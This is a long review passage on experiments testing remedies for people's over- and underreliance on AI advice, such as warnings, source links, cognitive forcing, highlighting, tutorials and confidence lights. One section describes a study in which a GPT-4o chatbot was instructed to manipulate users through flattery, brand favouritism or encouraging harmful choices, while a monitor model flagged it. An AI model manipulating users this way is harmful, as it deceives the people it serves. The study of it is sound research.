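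This experiment was larger than the one with meals, and its subject is closer to the decisions that worry people most. One possible explanation for the failure is that bias is hard to see in a single case, whereas anyone who looks at a plate can see that an ingredient is missing. If a system overstates the danger posed by one group of patients, each piece of its advice may seem defensible, and thinking harder about one patient won't reveal the pattern.

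Removing the recommendation worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

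This supports the idea behind evaluative AI, although a flag is much simpler than evidence for and against each option. However, participants may have mostly ignored the flags, which would protect them from a biased system but also prevent them from benefiting from a good one.

Palod and colleagues showed participants arguments for and against an AI's answer, an approach closer in content to Miller's proposal. But participants still saw which answer the AI had chosen, and the results were inconclusive.

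### Hiding part of the solution

A partial explanation should make people think because they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

People who saw a partial explanation relied on wrong suggestions less than people who saw none. People who saw the full explanation relied on them even less, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues note in their summary of the research. If thinking for oneself mattered most, the partial explanation should have worked better than the full one.

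The maze experiments suggest why it didn't. If an explanation makes mistakes easy to see, hiding half of it removes half of what people could use to check the answer. Withholding information makes more sense when the explanation persuades people without helping them check, as a chatbot's argument for a wrong answer often does. These two tasks did not test that kind of explanation.

### Conversations with chatbots

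Most evidence on forcing comes from single decisions with fixed options. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it in longer conversations with 150 participants. Each participant used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris in 15 turns and research a work presentation in 13. Ten of the chatbot's messages followed instructions to steer participants, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or encouraging something harmful. In one, it described a hotel warmly although a nearby alternative had better ratings and cost less.

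For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and a message prompted the participant to reflect. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to write a reply before continuing.

| | Followed the steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Warning that participants could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

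Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the suggestions. The written reply added no detectable benefit, though the researchers had predicted it would work best. The two warnings did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that writing a reply did harm.

Two more groups learned about manipulative tactics before the conversation, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. That exercise did not significantly reduce how often people followed the suggestions either.

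An interruption may compete with the task for attention. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often in the middle of a task than at a quieter moment. Someone who wants to finish planning a trip may write anything that will end the interruption.

The experiment did not test whether answering first would help in a conversation. Participants wrote their replies after the chatbot had made its suggestion, so they never committed to a preference of their own. Following a suggestion also isn't always a mistake, since a person may prefer the more expensive hotel.

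Requiring people to write their own answer before seeing the AI's would be difficult to build into a chatbot. People often ask open questions because they have no answer yet, and few would write one before each of 28 replies. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried a gentler approach, an interface that shows writers how closely their text matches the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make people more aware of what they were reusing, but only four people tested it.

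### Anchored to one's own mistake

Buçinca and colleagues recommend that people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, partly because Green and Chen (2019) found that people made better decisions in that order. Someone who sees the recommendation first may never seriously consider another answer. This tendency to stay too close to a starting answer is called anchoring.

But a person who answers first can become anchored to their own answer. Holmberg and colleagues argue, though they did not test this, that forcing people to predict an outcome keeps their analysis separate from the AI's, and that they then interpret its output in light of their own prediction. For example, a lawyer who has just decided that a precedent supports her client already has reasons for that view. If the AI disagrees, she may look for flaws in its answer more carefully than in her own.

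Such stubbornness could make people much less accurate. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They were reluctant to accept any advice (the criterion, c, was about 0.63) and only slightly able to tell good advice from bad (d′ was about 0.43). If the AI were right in 75 of 100 disagreements, people who behaved this way would get about 46 of those questions right, compared with 75 if they always followed the AI.

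Those figures don't show that answering first caused the reluctance, because they include no comparison with people who saw the AI's answer from the start. People may also have had good reasons to trust their own answers. But the figures suggest that the benefit of answering first depends on the user. It is most useful to someone who is often right when they disagree with the AI, such as an experienced radiologist. A beginner using an accurate system may do better seeing its answer first.

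### Time, annoyance and abandonment

A forcing step takes time even when the AI is right. Suppose the paralegal's firm adds one to 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and it helps her correct two of the ten, roughly the rate in the meal experiment. The step saves the firm $400 if it doesn't also make her reject right answers. Waiting 30 seconds for each answer would cost about $33 of her time, while researching every question first would cost $4,000.

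A 30-second delay is appealing because it is easy to add, but while that is enough time to study a plate of food, it is far too little to research a judgment. A user would probably catch fewer mistakes than if she had time to do that research. Many chatbots already make people wait while they generate a long chain of reasoning, and users can spend that time reading their email instead of thinking about the question.

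People also tend to avoid mental effort. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found this across a wide range of tasks and people, according to *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which users preferred automated assistance because it was easier, even though it did less for their thinking. Repetition may make matters worse, and *Who Does What?* cites "alert fatigue" among physicians, as well as research suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias.

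Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that in consumer products, "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands improve their decisions. He thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept more friction. This is an expert's opinion. Average ratings in the meal experiment differed only slightly, which suggests that mild friction may not drive everyone away, but those participants were paid to finish and couldn't switch to a rival product.

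A company that sells a chatbot to the public therefore has little commercial reason to add a forcing step. Users would notice every delay but rarely a mistake they had avoided, and a competitor could advertise faster answers. An employer has more reason to add one because it pays for its staff's mistakes as well as their time. A law firm could require its lawyers to record their own view before they open an AI system's answer, and choose software that enforces this. A lawyer who uses an ordinary chatbot independently would have to enforce the rule herself.

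## How do the remedies compare, and why does each fall short alone?

No remedy has reliably reduced both overreliance and underreliance across more than one kind of task. Several have helped in particular experiments, mostly where people could easily check the answer. The remedies are hard to rank because researchers usually test them one at a time, with different questions, participants and AI systems.

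### Three remedies in one experiment

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three remedies on the same questions. The 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from ChatGPT and answered again. They earned a small bonus for right answers.

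One group saw only the advice and the reasons for it. For the second group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The third group saw red or pink highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. The fourth group received an "implicit answer", a form of cognitive forcing that left out the conclusion. These participants had to work out for themselves which LSAT option the argument supported, or do the last step of the jar calculation.

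The LSAT advice was right half the time. For the jars, advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the participant's first guess, and participants counted as following it if they moved their guess more than halfway towards it. The figures below cover only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed.

| | LSAT: rejected right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: rejected good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
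|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 34% | 56% | 20% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 26% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 48% | 38% | 20% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 42% | 37% | 55% | 45% |

Highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced overreliance on the LSAT questions. People in these groups also rejected correct advice more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

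The implicit answer also reduced overreliance on the jars, but people no longer told good advice from bad, following each 45% of the time. Bo and colleagues report that the rise in underreliance was not significant at this cut-off (p = .17). When they counted any movement towards the advice, underreliance rose from 9% to 33%, a highly significant increase. They suggest that some people thought the advice wasn't worth the effort of the calculation.

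The disclaimer was the only remedy that lowered both errors on the LSAT questions, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. Bo and colleagues' conclusion that the disclaimer improved reliance depends on the ratio of the rate of following right advice to the rate of following wrong advice, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04).

This ratio is a poor measure of judgement because people can raise it just by becoming more cautious. The paralegal's warning banner would raise her ratio from 1.6 to 2.5 without making her better at spotting mistakes. Caution can't explain the disclaimer's result, since people also followed slightly more of the right advice, and their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. But Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's 12 times, testing each of the three remedies on the LSAT and at three cut-offs for the jars. Only one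 comparison was significant, so it may well be a fluke.

None of the remedies detectably improved final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% for first answers to 46.1% for final answers. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so it could help only by making them think again. That might explain why it seemed to work better on the LSAT questions than on the jar questions. One LSAT question asked why cyclists who always wear helmets have fewer collisions when compulsory helmets don't reduce collisions overall. The answer is that only very careful riders wear helmets when they don't have to. A reader can check that by thinking about it, but can't count the chickpeas hidden in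 the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues instead suggest that the difference arose because the jar advice was longer and more detailed. They used only two questions of each kind, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

Everyone in the experiment answered first, so the results show only what a disclaimer, highlighting or an implicit answer adds for people who have already committed to a view.

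### Confidence and time

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one (p = .02). The disclaimer did somewhat better, since people in that group who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong (p = .04). On the jar questions, only the implicit-answer group gained more confidence from right choices than from wrong ones.

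Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring, even though it had the least effect on what they did. People who often used chatbots rated the advice more highly than others did, but were no more or less likely to follow it, even when it was wrong.

The disclaimer added little to the time people spent on the advice. Highlighting added more, and the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time spent on the jar advice. The extra time did not improve judgement, since the remedy that took the least time had the best results on the LSAT.

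### The remedies side by side

Each row of the table compares people who had a remedy with people in the same experiment who did not. The percentages can't be compared across rows, because the tasks differ and some studies count only cases of disagreement.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Evidence | Accepting wrong answers | Rejecting right answers | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
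| Short text about AI | Doubt about all answers | Puppart and Aru, 36 pupils | 56% to 49%, not significant | 19% to 37% | About 3 minutes, once |
| Workshop with practice | Choice of prompts, follow-up questions | Clerc and colleagues, 116 pupils | Poor prompts: 67% to 52% | Good prompts: 21% to 26%, not significant | Two hours, once |
| Explanation | How convincing the answer seems | Kim and colleagues, 308 adults | 78% to 83% | 33% to 22% | More to read |
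| Source links | Ease of checking | Kim and colleagues, 308 adults | 78% to 68% | 33% to 27% | Time to open and read them |
| AI label | Opinion of the text | Lin and Zhang, 433 adults | False posts seemed more credible | True posts seemed less credible | Almost none |
| General warning, LSAT | Doubt about all answers | Bo and colleagues, about 100 adults per group | 56% to 44%, not significant | 34% to 29%, not significant | Almost none |
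| General warning, cell pictures | Doubt about all answers | Vicente and Matute, 198 and 243 adults | 30% to 17%, then 35% to 32% when repeated | 3% to 5% in the repeat | Almost none |
| Highlighted words, LSAT | Doubt about parts of an answer | Bo and colleagues, about 100 adults per group | 56% to 38% | 34% to 48%, not significant | More reading time |
| Delay, button or answering first | Effort before accepting | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 adults | 64% to 48% | About 28% to 33%, possibly chance | Up to 30 seconds or a first attempt, every time |
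| Implicit answer, LSAT | Effort before accepting | Bo and colleagues, about 100 adults per group | 56% to 37% | 34% to 42%, not significant | More time on every answer |

In most rows, people who accepted fewer wrong answers also rejected more right ones. Explanations had the opposite effect: people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

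Source links are the clearest exception, since they reduced both errors. They had the best result in the table, but people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with links.

The evidence on general warnings is more mixed than the table shows. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw ChatGPT argue for the other. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the standard warning and 15.3% without it.

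This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students rarely followed ChatGPT's advice anyway, so the warning could not reduce this much. Kıyak and colleagues also made every case ambiguous, so students had no clearly wrong advice to resist. The 95% interval for the warning's effect on the odds of switching ranges from a 54% decrease to more than a doubling, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible.

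Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the positive influences. Explanations based on examples or features had no effect, and neither did displays of the AI's uncertainty.

Such a count gives a study of 30 people the same weight as one of 1,000. The negative influences also include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are not plausible remedies. Cognitive forcing may also be less useful than the count suggests. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, it reduced overreliance but did not make people's decisions more accurate overall.

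### From a warning to a changed decision

A remedy can work as intended and still prevent few mistakes, because a person must take several more steps to correct a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully and changing one's decision. The person must also notice the remedy if it is a warning or a signal on the screen.

Suppose a law firm adds a notice to its chatbot, saying that the chatbot sometimes invents cases. In this invented example, lawyers notice it for 80% of the wrong answers. They then doubt half of those answers, try to check half of the ones they doubt, and find the mistake in 60% of their checks. When they find one, they correct it 90% of the time. The share of wrong answers that they correct because of the notice is:

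> 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108, or about 11%

The firm could make the notice more alarming, so that lawyers doubt the answer 90% of the time when they notice it. It could also connect the chatbot to a legal database, so that 90% of checks find the mistake.

| Wrong answers remaining in play, out of 1,000 | First notice | Alarming notice | Alarming notice and database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer notices the notice | 800 | 800 | 800 |
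| The lawyer doubts the answer | 400 | 720 | 720 |
| The lawyer tries to check it | 200 | 360 | 360 |
| The check finds the mistake | 120 | 216 | 324 |
| The lawyer corrects it | 108 | 194 | 292 |

The more alarming notice raises the share of corrected mistakes to 19%, and adding the database raises it to 29%. With these numbers, making any single step perfect would correct at most 22% of the mistakes, because the lawyers would still fail to correct the rest at the other steps. The database also helps more when lawyers have doubts. Adding it to the alarming notice lets them correct 97 more mistakes per 1,000, compared with the 54 more they would correct if it were added to the first notice.

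Real remedies won't follow this arithmetic exactly. An alarming notice may create doubt mainly in lawyers who are too busy to check, which would lower the share of doubters who check. Some remedies also combine several steps. In the maze experiments, people who saw a line pass through a wall had noticed, doubted and checked the answer all at once. Lawyers who know the case law will also catch some mistakes without any notice.

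Still, there is evidence that some people doubt an answer but accept it anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did while they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that gave some plausible false information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people who overrelied heavily often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task at the start. Some also hesitated over false information and then accepted it. A stronger warning would do little for people who already have doubts but don't act on them.

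People also often don't open the sources an AI links to, and when they do, they often still fail to correct its errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened sources about a quarter of the time. When they did, they corrected 37% of the AI's wrong answers, so they checked and corrected only about 9% of the wrong answers that came with links. Some of these people would have answered correctly without opening a source.

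Each remedy therefore falls short on its own. A warning may make a lawyer doubt an answer, but doesn't give her a way to check it. A link makes checking easier, but someone who has no doubts won't open it. A delay gives people time to think, which helps only if thinking can reveal the mistake. A confidence signal shows people what to check, but misdirects them if the system is confidently wrong.

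Advertising can also undermine a warning. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organisation that warns users about an AI system often also markets it as reliable. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that included a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had claimed without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Customers who believed that claim had less reason to take a disclaimer seriously.

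Lawyers have had plenty of other warnings, including a New York court's decision in June 2023 to penalise the use of invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. By 14 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed 1,434 court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, but it shows that publicity hasn't eliminated the problem.

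### Losing right answers

The five steps also show how remedies lead people to reject right answers. Someone who doubts a right answer will keep it if they can check it successfully. If they can't check it, they must either accept it anyway or reject it, and people who reject answers on doubt alone lose right ones along with wrong ones.

People can miss out on an AI's correct answers even when nobody has warned them about it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people used chatbots to assess ten medical scenarios. The language models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. Much of what the models could contribute was missing from people's final answers, so a remedy that makes people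 more suspicious of AI could easily make things worse.

### What caution costs when mistakes are rare

Puppart and Aru's experiment with a short AI literacy text shows what can happen when people become warier of AI but can't check its answers. They did not report sensitivity or the criterion, but their group averages are enough to calculate both.

| | Accepted right solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
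|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Literacy text | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

Pupils who read the text were less ready to accept ChatGPT's solutions, but they also seem to have been worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Acceptance of right solutions fell from 81% to 63%, and acceptance of wrong solutions fell from 56% to 49%. If the pupils had only become warier, acceptance of wrong solutions should have fallen further, to about 35%.

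The text may therefore have confused pupils as well as making them suspicious. But there were only 36 pupils, and even if all their decisions were independent, a 95% interval for the change in sensitivity would run from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of about 0.3. The data are compatible with no loss of sensitivity, or even a small gain.

Half of ChatGPT's solutions in the experiment were wrong, and caution is more useful when errors are that common. The next table applies the same acceptance rates to 1,000 answers from systems that make fewer mistakes.

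| Share of answers that are wrong | Fewer wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 89 |
| 20% | 14 | 142 |
| 2% | 1 | 174 |

A system that is wrong 2% of the time gives 20 wrong answers and 980 right ones per 1,000 questions. The text would prevent people from accepting about one of those wrong answers and lead them to reject about 174 more of the right ones. It would prevent more errors than it caused only if the system were wrong on more than about 71% of questions.

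The two errors don't usually cost the same, though. If rejecting a right answer costs the paralegal's firm $40 for an hour of research, and accepting a wrong one costs it $200, then per 1,000 answers the text would add about $7,000 in research and save about $300 in mistakes. The text would save the firm money overall only if an accepted mistake cost more than about $4,800. A mistake in a court brief could easily cost that much, but most mistakes in everyday chatbot use probably don't.

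Source links do much better in the same calculation. At the rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding them to a system that is wrong 2% of the time would lead people to accept two fewer wrong answers and about 61 more right ones per 1,000 answers.

These figures are only illustrations, because people would probably accept more answers, right or wrong, from a system that is nearly always right. But as AI systems make fewer mistakes, a remedy that only makes people cautious prevents fewer errors and leads people to reject more right answers.

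### Do single remedies really fail?

Some remedies have produced good results on their own, so the claim that none works alone is too strong. Besides source links, these include the coloured line in the largest mazes, the first-person hedges that Kim, Liao and colleagues tested, and Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's stated confidence weakly predicted whether people switched.

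Some of these successes hold only under limited conditions. The random hedges, for example, would have done harm if the AI had been much more accurate. The success of Morrill and Noetel's text is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason not to generalize from the Estonian result to all short texts.

The coloured line, the links and the explanations that cited evidence all gave people something to compare the answer with. They are the best evidence that a single change to an interface can improve judgement as well as caution. But the mazes were unusually easy to check, most people ignored the links, and a 12% improvement leaves many wrong decisions.

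The evidence therefore fits a weaker claim, that single remedies can help but none has removed most of the errors across several kinds of task. Even this claim has less support than the number of experiments suggests, because many of the samples, including those of Puppart and Aru, Cabrera and colleagues, and Palod and colleagues, were too small to detect a moderate benefit. A remedy that had no significant effect may therefore still work.

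Researchers have also rarely looked at what happens between a remedy and a decision. In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined checking and two examined doubt. None examined both doubt and checking, so a warning that failed in one of these studies might still work once checking is easy.

The experiments are also limited by the AI systems they used. Bo and colleagues, Puppart and Aru, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues all used GPT-4o, and many other experiments used simulated advice. GPT-4o made some mistakes that a careful reader could see, such as a weight of −200 grams. Newer systems probably make fewer mistakes of that kind, and their remaining ones may be harder to notice. If so, a reminder to read carefully would help less than it did in these experiments, and people would have a greater need for something outside the answer to check it against.

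## What happened when remedies were combined?

The most encouraging result for combined remedies comes from a 2026 trial in which physicians reasoned better when they saw both a chatbot's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation. In most other experiments, adding a second remedy had little detectable benefit, and it sometimes seemed to weaken the first.

The simplest way to test a combination of remedies is to compare people who get all of them with people who get none. This shows whether the combination works, but not which remedies matter or whether they strengthen each other. To find that out, researchers also need groups that get each remedy alone.

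In the invented law firm whose chatbot makes up cases, the legal database helped lawyers correct more mistakes when the on-screen notice was alarming than when it was mild. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one remedy depends on another. If the firm had only compared the database and alarming notice together with the mild notice alone, it wouldn't have known how much of the gain came from the database.

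### A traffic light for medical advice

Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians already had AI training. According to the trial's registration, they needed at least ten hours of it, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating the output.

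One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first cue, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second, below it, was a percentage and a coloured light for that recommendation. The percentage was the average confidence of three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), used to reduce the effect of any one model being badly calibrated.

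| Average confidence of the three models | Light | Intended message |
|---|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Red | Examine this closely |
| At or above the benchmark accuracy, but below 100% | Orange | Stay alert |
| 100% | Green | The models are fully confident, but the usual AI warnings apply |

Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% from three models would average 85% and turn the light red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 70% would average 90% and turn it orange, even though the lowest rating was the same. Averaging limits the influence of a single overconfident model, but it can also obscure a low rating given by the only model to detect a mistake.

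Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = .016). The true benefit could therefore be too small to matter much, or about as large as the 14.0-point drop in physicians' scores that planted errors caused in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The final sample was larger than the 50 physicians planned in the registration, but still small.

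Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists how reviewers awarded the points. The reviewers did not know which group a physician was in. Physicians earned 18 points for naming the most accurate diagnosis as their top choice, or nine for a reasonable alternative. They also earned one point for each plausible diagnosis on their list of three, one for each correct finding for or against it, and up to one for each of up to three next steps. If 18 points is about half of what a case can earn, getting one more of the six diagnoses right would raise a physician's average by about eight percentage points. The cues may therefore have been worth roughly one extra correct diagnosis per physician.

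### Flawed and sound recommendations

The trial's stated aim was to reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong advice, but its score measures how well physicians reasoned, not whether they followed ChatGPT. The abstract gives one score difference for all six cases combined, which could have several explanations. The cues may have helped physicians reject flawed recommendations, or made them more confident in sound ones. They may also have made physicians doubt some sound recommendations, but helped them enough with the flawed ones to outweigh this.

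The difference between these possibilities matters because half of the trial's recommendations were wrong. The table shows three hypothetical patterns that would each produce the 7.6-point gain, and what each would mean if only one recommendation in ten were wrong.

| Change on sound recommendations | Change on flawed recommendations | Average when half are wrong | Average when one in ten is wrong |
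|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 | +10.2 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

In the last row, a hospital with a fairly reliable chatbot would do worse with the cues than without them. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the effect across colours, which would help distinguish these patterns. If physicians improved mainly on cases with a red light and did no worse on the others, that would be good evidence that they used the light to decide where to look.

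### What made the difference?

The trial compared both cues together with no cues, so it did not test whether they interacted. Physicians saw either both cues or neither, so the accuracy figure or the light alone may have produced the whole effect. The usual AI warnings beside a green light may also have contributed. The light probably mattered more than the accuracy figure, since only the light differed from case to case. But a stated error rate seemed to help in Vicente and Matute's first experiment with pictures of cells, so the accuracy figure may have contributed too.

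The value of training is just as unclear, because every physician in both groups had taken a course. Nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have gained more from the cues, gained less, or ignored them. The cues still raised scores, which suggests that ten hours of training had left room for improvement.

The result has another possible explanation. Besides encouraging physicians to think, the light gave them three AI models' opinion on whether the recommendation was right. A physician who abandoned a recommendation because the light was red may have simply deferred to those models instead of ChatGPT. That would still help patients if the models were right, but it would not make the physician any better at judging medical advice.

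The light may also have worked better because the errors were planted. Researchers wrote them into the recommendations, and a model may easily detect a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and the models that rate its recommendations might make the same ones. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder test of the light.

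### A tutorial with highlighted explanations

Unlike the physician trial, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested each remedy alone as well as both together. Its 249 participants solved multiple-choice logic puzzles in two rounds of six. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four puzzles in each round.

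Between the rounds, half of the participants did a tutorial with four more puzzles. It showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes they had made. The AI gave misleading advice on two of the four puzzles, so the tutorial also showed that the AI could be wrong. The other half solved the same puzzles without feedback. Throughout the experiment, about half of each group also saw explanations, which highlighted the five phrases that had most influenced the AI.

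He and colleagues set a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several hypotheses. At that threshold, neither the tutorial nor the highlighting had a significant effect on accuracy or any measure of reliance in the second round. There was also no sign of an interaction, since the tutorial made about the same difference with highlighting as without it (p was between .75 and .99 on six measures). But with about 62 people in each group, the study could have missed an interaction of roughly 10 percentage points in accuracy, in either direction.

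This combination may have failed because the tutorial taught people about the puzzles and their own mistakes, but not how to use the highlighting to check an answer. Only 28.3% of those who saw the highlighting found it more than slightly helpful. People can't tell whether the AI's conclusion follows just from knowing that it focused on a phrase about ulcer medicines.

Participants averaged 56.9% over the two rounds, although they would have got 66.7% by always following the AI.

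### Did the tutorial harm modest people?

He et al. report that the tutorial had opposite effects on different people. After each round, participants estimated how many puzzles they got right. Of those who took the tutorial, 37 had underestimated their score in the first round and 50 had overestimated it.

| | Underestimated themselves: before | After | Overestimated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
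| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Switched to right advice | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

People who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse on all three measures. Those who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve, but the change did not meet the paper's threshold for significance. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the underestimators too much confidence in themselves, or that seeing the AI make a mistake made them less willing to take its advice. They think the opposite effects cancelled out in the overall comparison.

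Regression to the mean could produce much of the same pattern without any tutorial. People who happen to score unusually well on six puzzles are more likely to have underestimated their score and will probably do less well next time, while people who score unusually badly are more likely to have overestimated theirs and will probably improve. The before-and-after comparison included only people who had taken the tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from regression to the mean. Comparing them with people who had misjudged themselves but received no feedback would be a fairer test.

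The same problem affects the paper's most positive finding, that the tutorial made self-assessments more accurate. The average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 puzzles, but the analysis excluded everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, the only people whose error could not fall.

The combination that came closest to being useful was the tutorial with highlighting, among people who had overestimated themselves. Their accuracy rose by 10 points after the tutorial if they also saw highlighting, but didn't rise without it. With only 50 people, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .241).

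### A tutorial about the explanations themselves

Training and explanations worked better together when the training taught people to use the explanations. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, whose writers had never stayed at the hotel. In each of three experiments, 480 participants judged 20 reviews apiece. The main AI model classified 86.3% of the reviews correctly.

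Some participants read guidelines based on patterns in the data, for example that genuine reviews contain more detail about the room and its location. Others practised on ten reviews and then saw the correct answer, with words the model associated with genuine reviews highlighted in green and words it associated with fake ones in red. "Chicago" was red because people inventing a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places.

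In the first experiment, participants received no help from the AI after training, and their accuracy was about 60% with every kind of tutorial. People who had both the guidelines and examples did no better than people who had just one of them, although 90% of those who had both called the tutorial useful.

The second experiment gave everyone both kinds of training, then varied the help they received while judging reviews. Red and green highlighting raised accuracy to roughly 70%. Adding the model's verdict, the guidelines and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate did not raise it significantly further. Participants given all of this still scored well below the 86% they could have reached by copying the verdict, so they must have rejected many correct verdicts. Because everyone received the training, the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

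The third experiment did compare people with and without the tutorial. Everyone saw highlighted words but no verdict. One kind of highlighting came from the original model and two came from BERT, a more complex language model. The tutorial improved people's accuracy with all three kinds. It explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy, while the kind of highlighting explained about 13%. BERT classified more reviews correctly than the original model, but its highlights were less useful to people.

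This is good evidence that a tutorial can add something to an explanation, but Lai and colleagues report only the separate effects of the tutorial and the highlighting, not their interaction. The third experiment also had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the tutorial makes highlighting more useful or just makes people better at spotting fakes. The main outcome was accuracy, and participants in that experiment received no verdict from the model to accept or reject. They may have learned to interpret the model's clues without learning when the model was wrong.

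The contrast with He and colleagues' experiment still suggests pairing highlighting with training in how to interpret it. Lai and colleagues taught people to interpret the same red and green words that they saw later, whereas He and colleagues' tutorial dealt with something other than the highlighting. The tasks also differed, so the training is only a possible reason for the different results and needs testing.

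Later work gives a reason to be careful about adding explanations to a package of remedies. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Gaole He, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the tutorial experiment, describes further studies of training and explanations, including an exercise in debugging an AI system. It concludes that explanations based on analogies, and interfaces that let people discuss an AI's reasons with it, may make users think they understand the system better than they do, which can lead them to rely on it too much.

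### Links with explanations

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and source links, separately and together, in an experiment with the fictional AI Theta. The averages show how much an explanation added with and without source links.

| What the explanation was added to | Change in agreement with right answers | Change in agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| An answer without links | +11.0 points | +4.6 points |
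| An answer with links | +6.5 points | +8.7 points |

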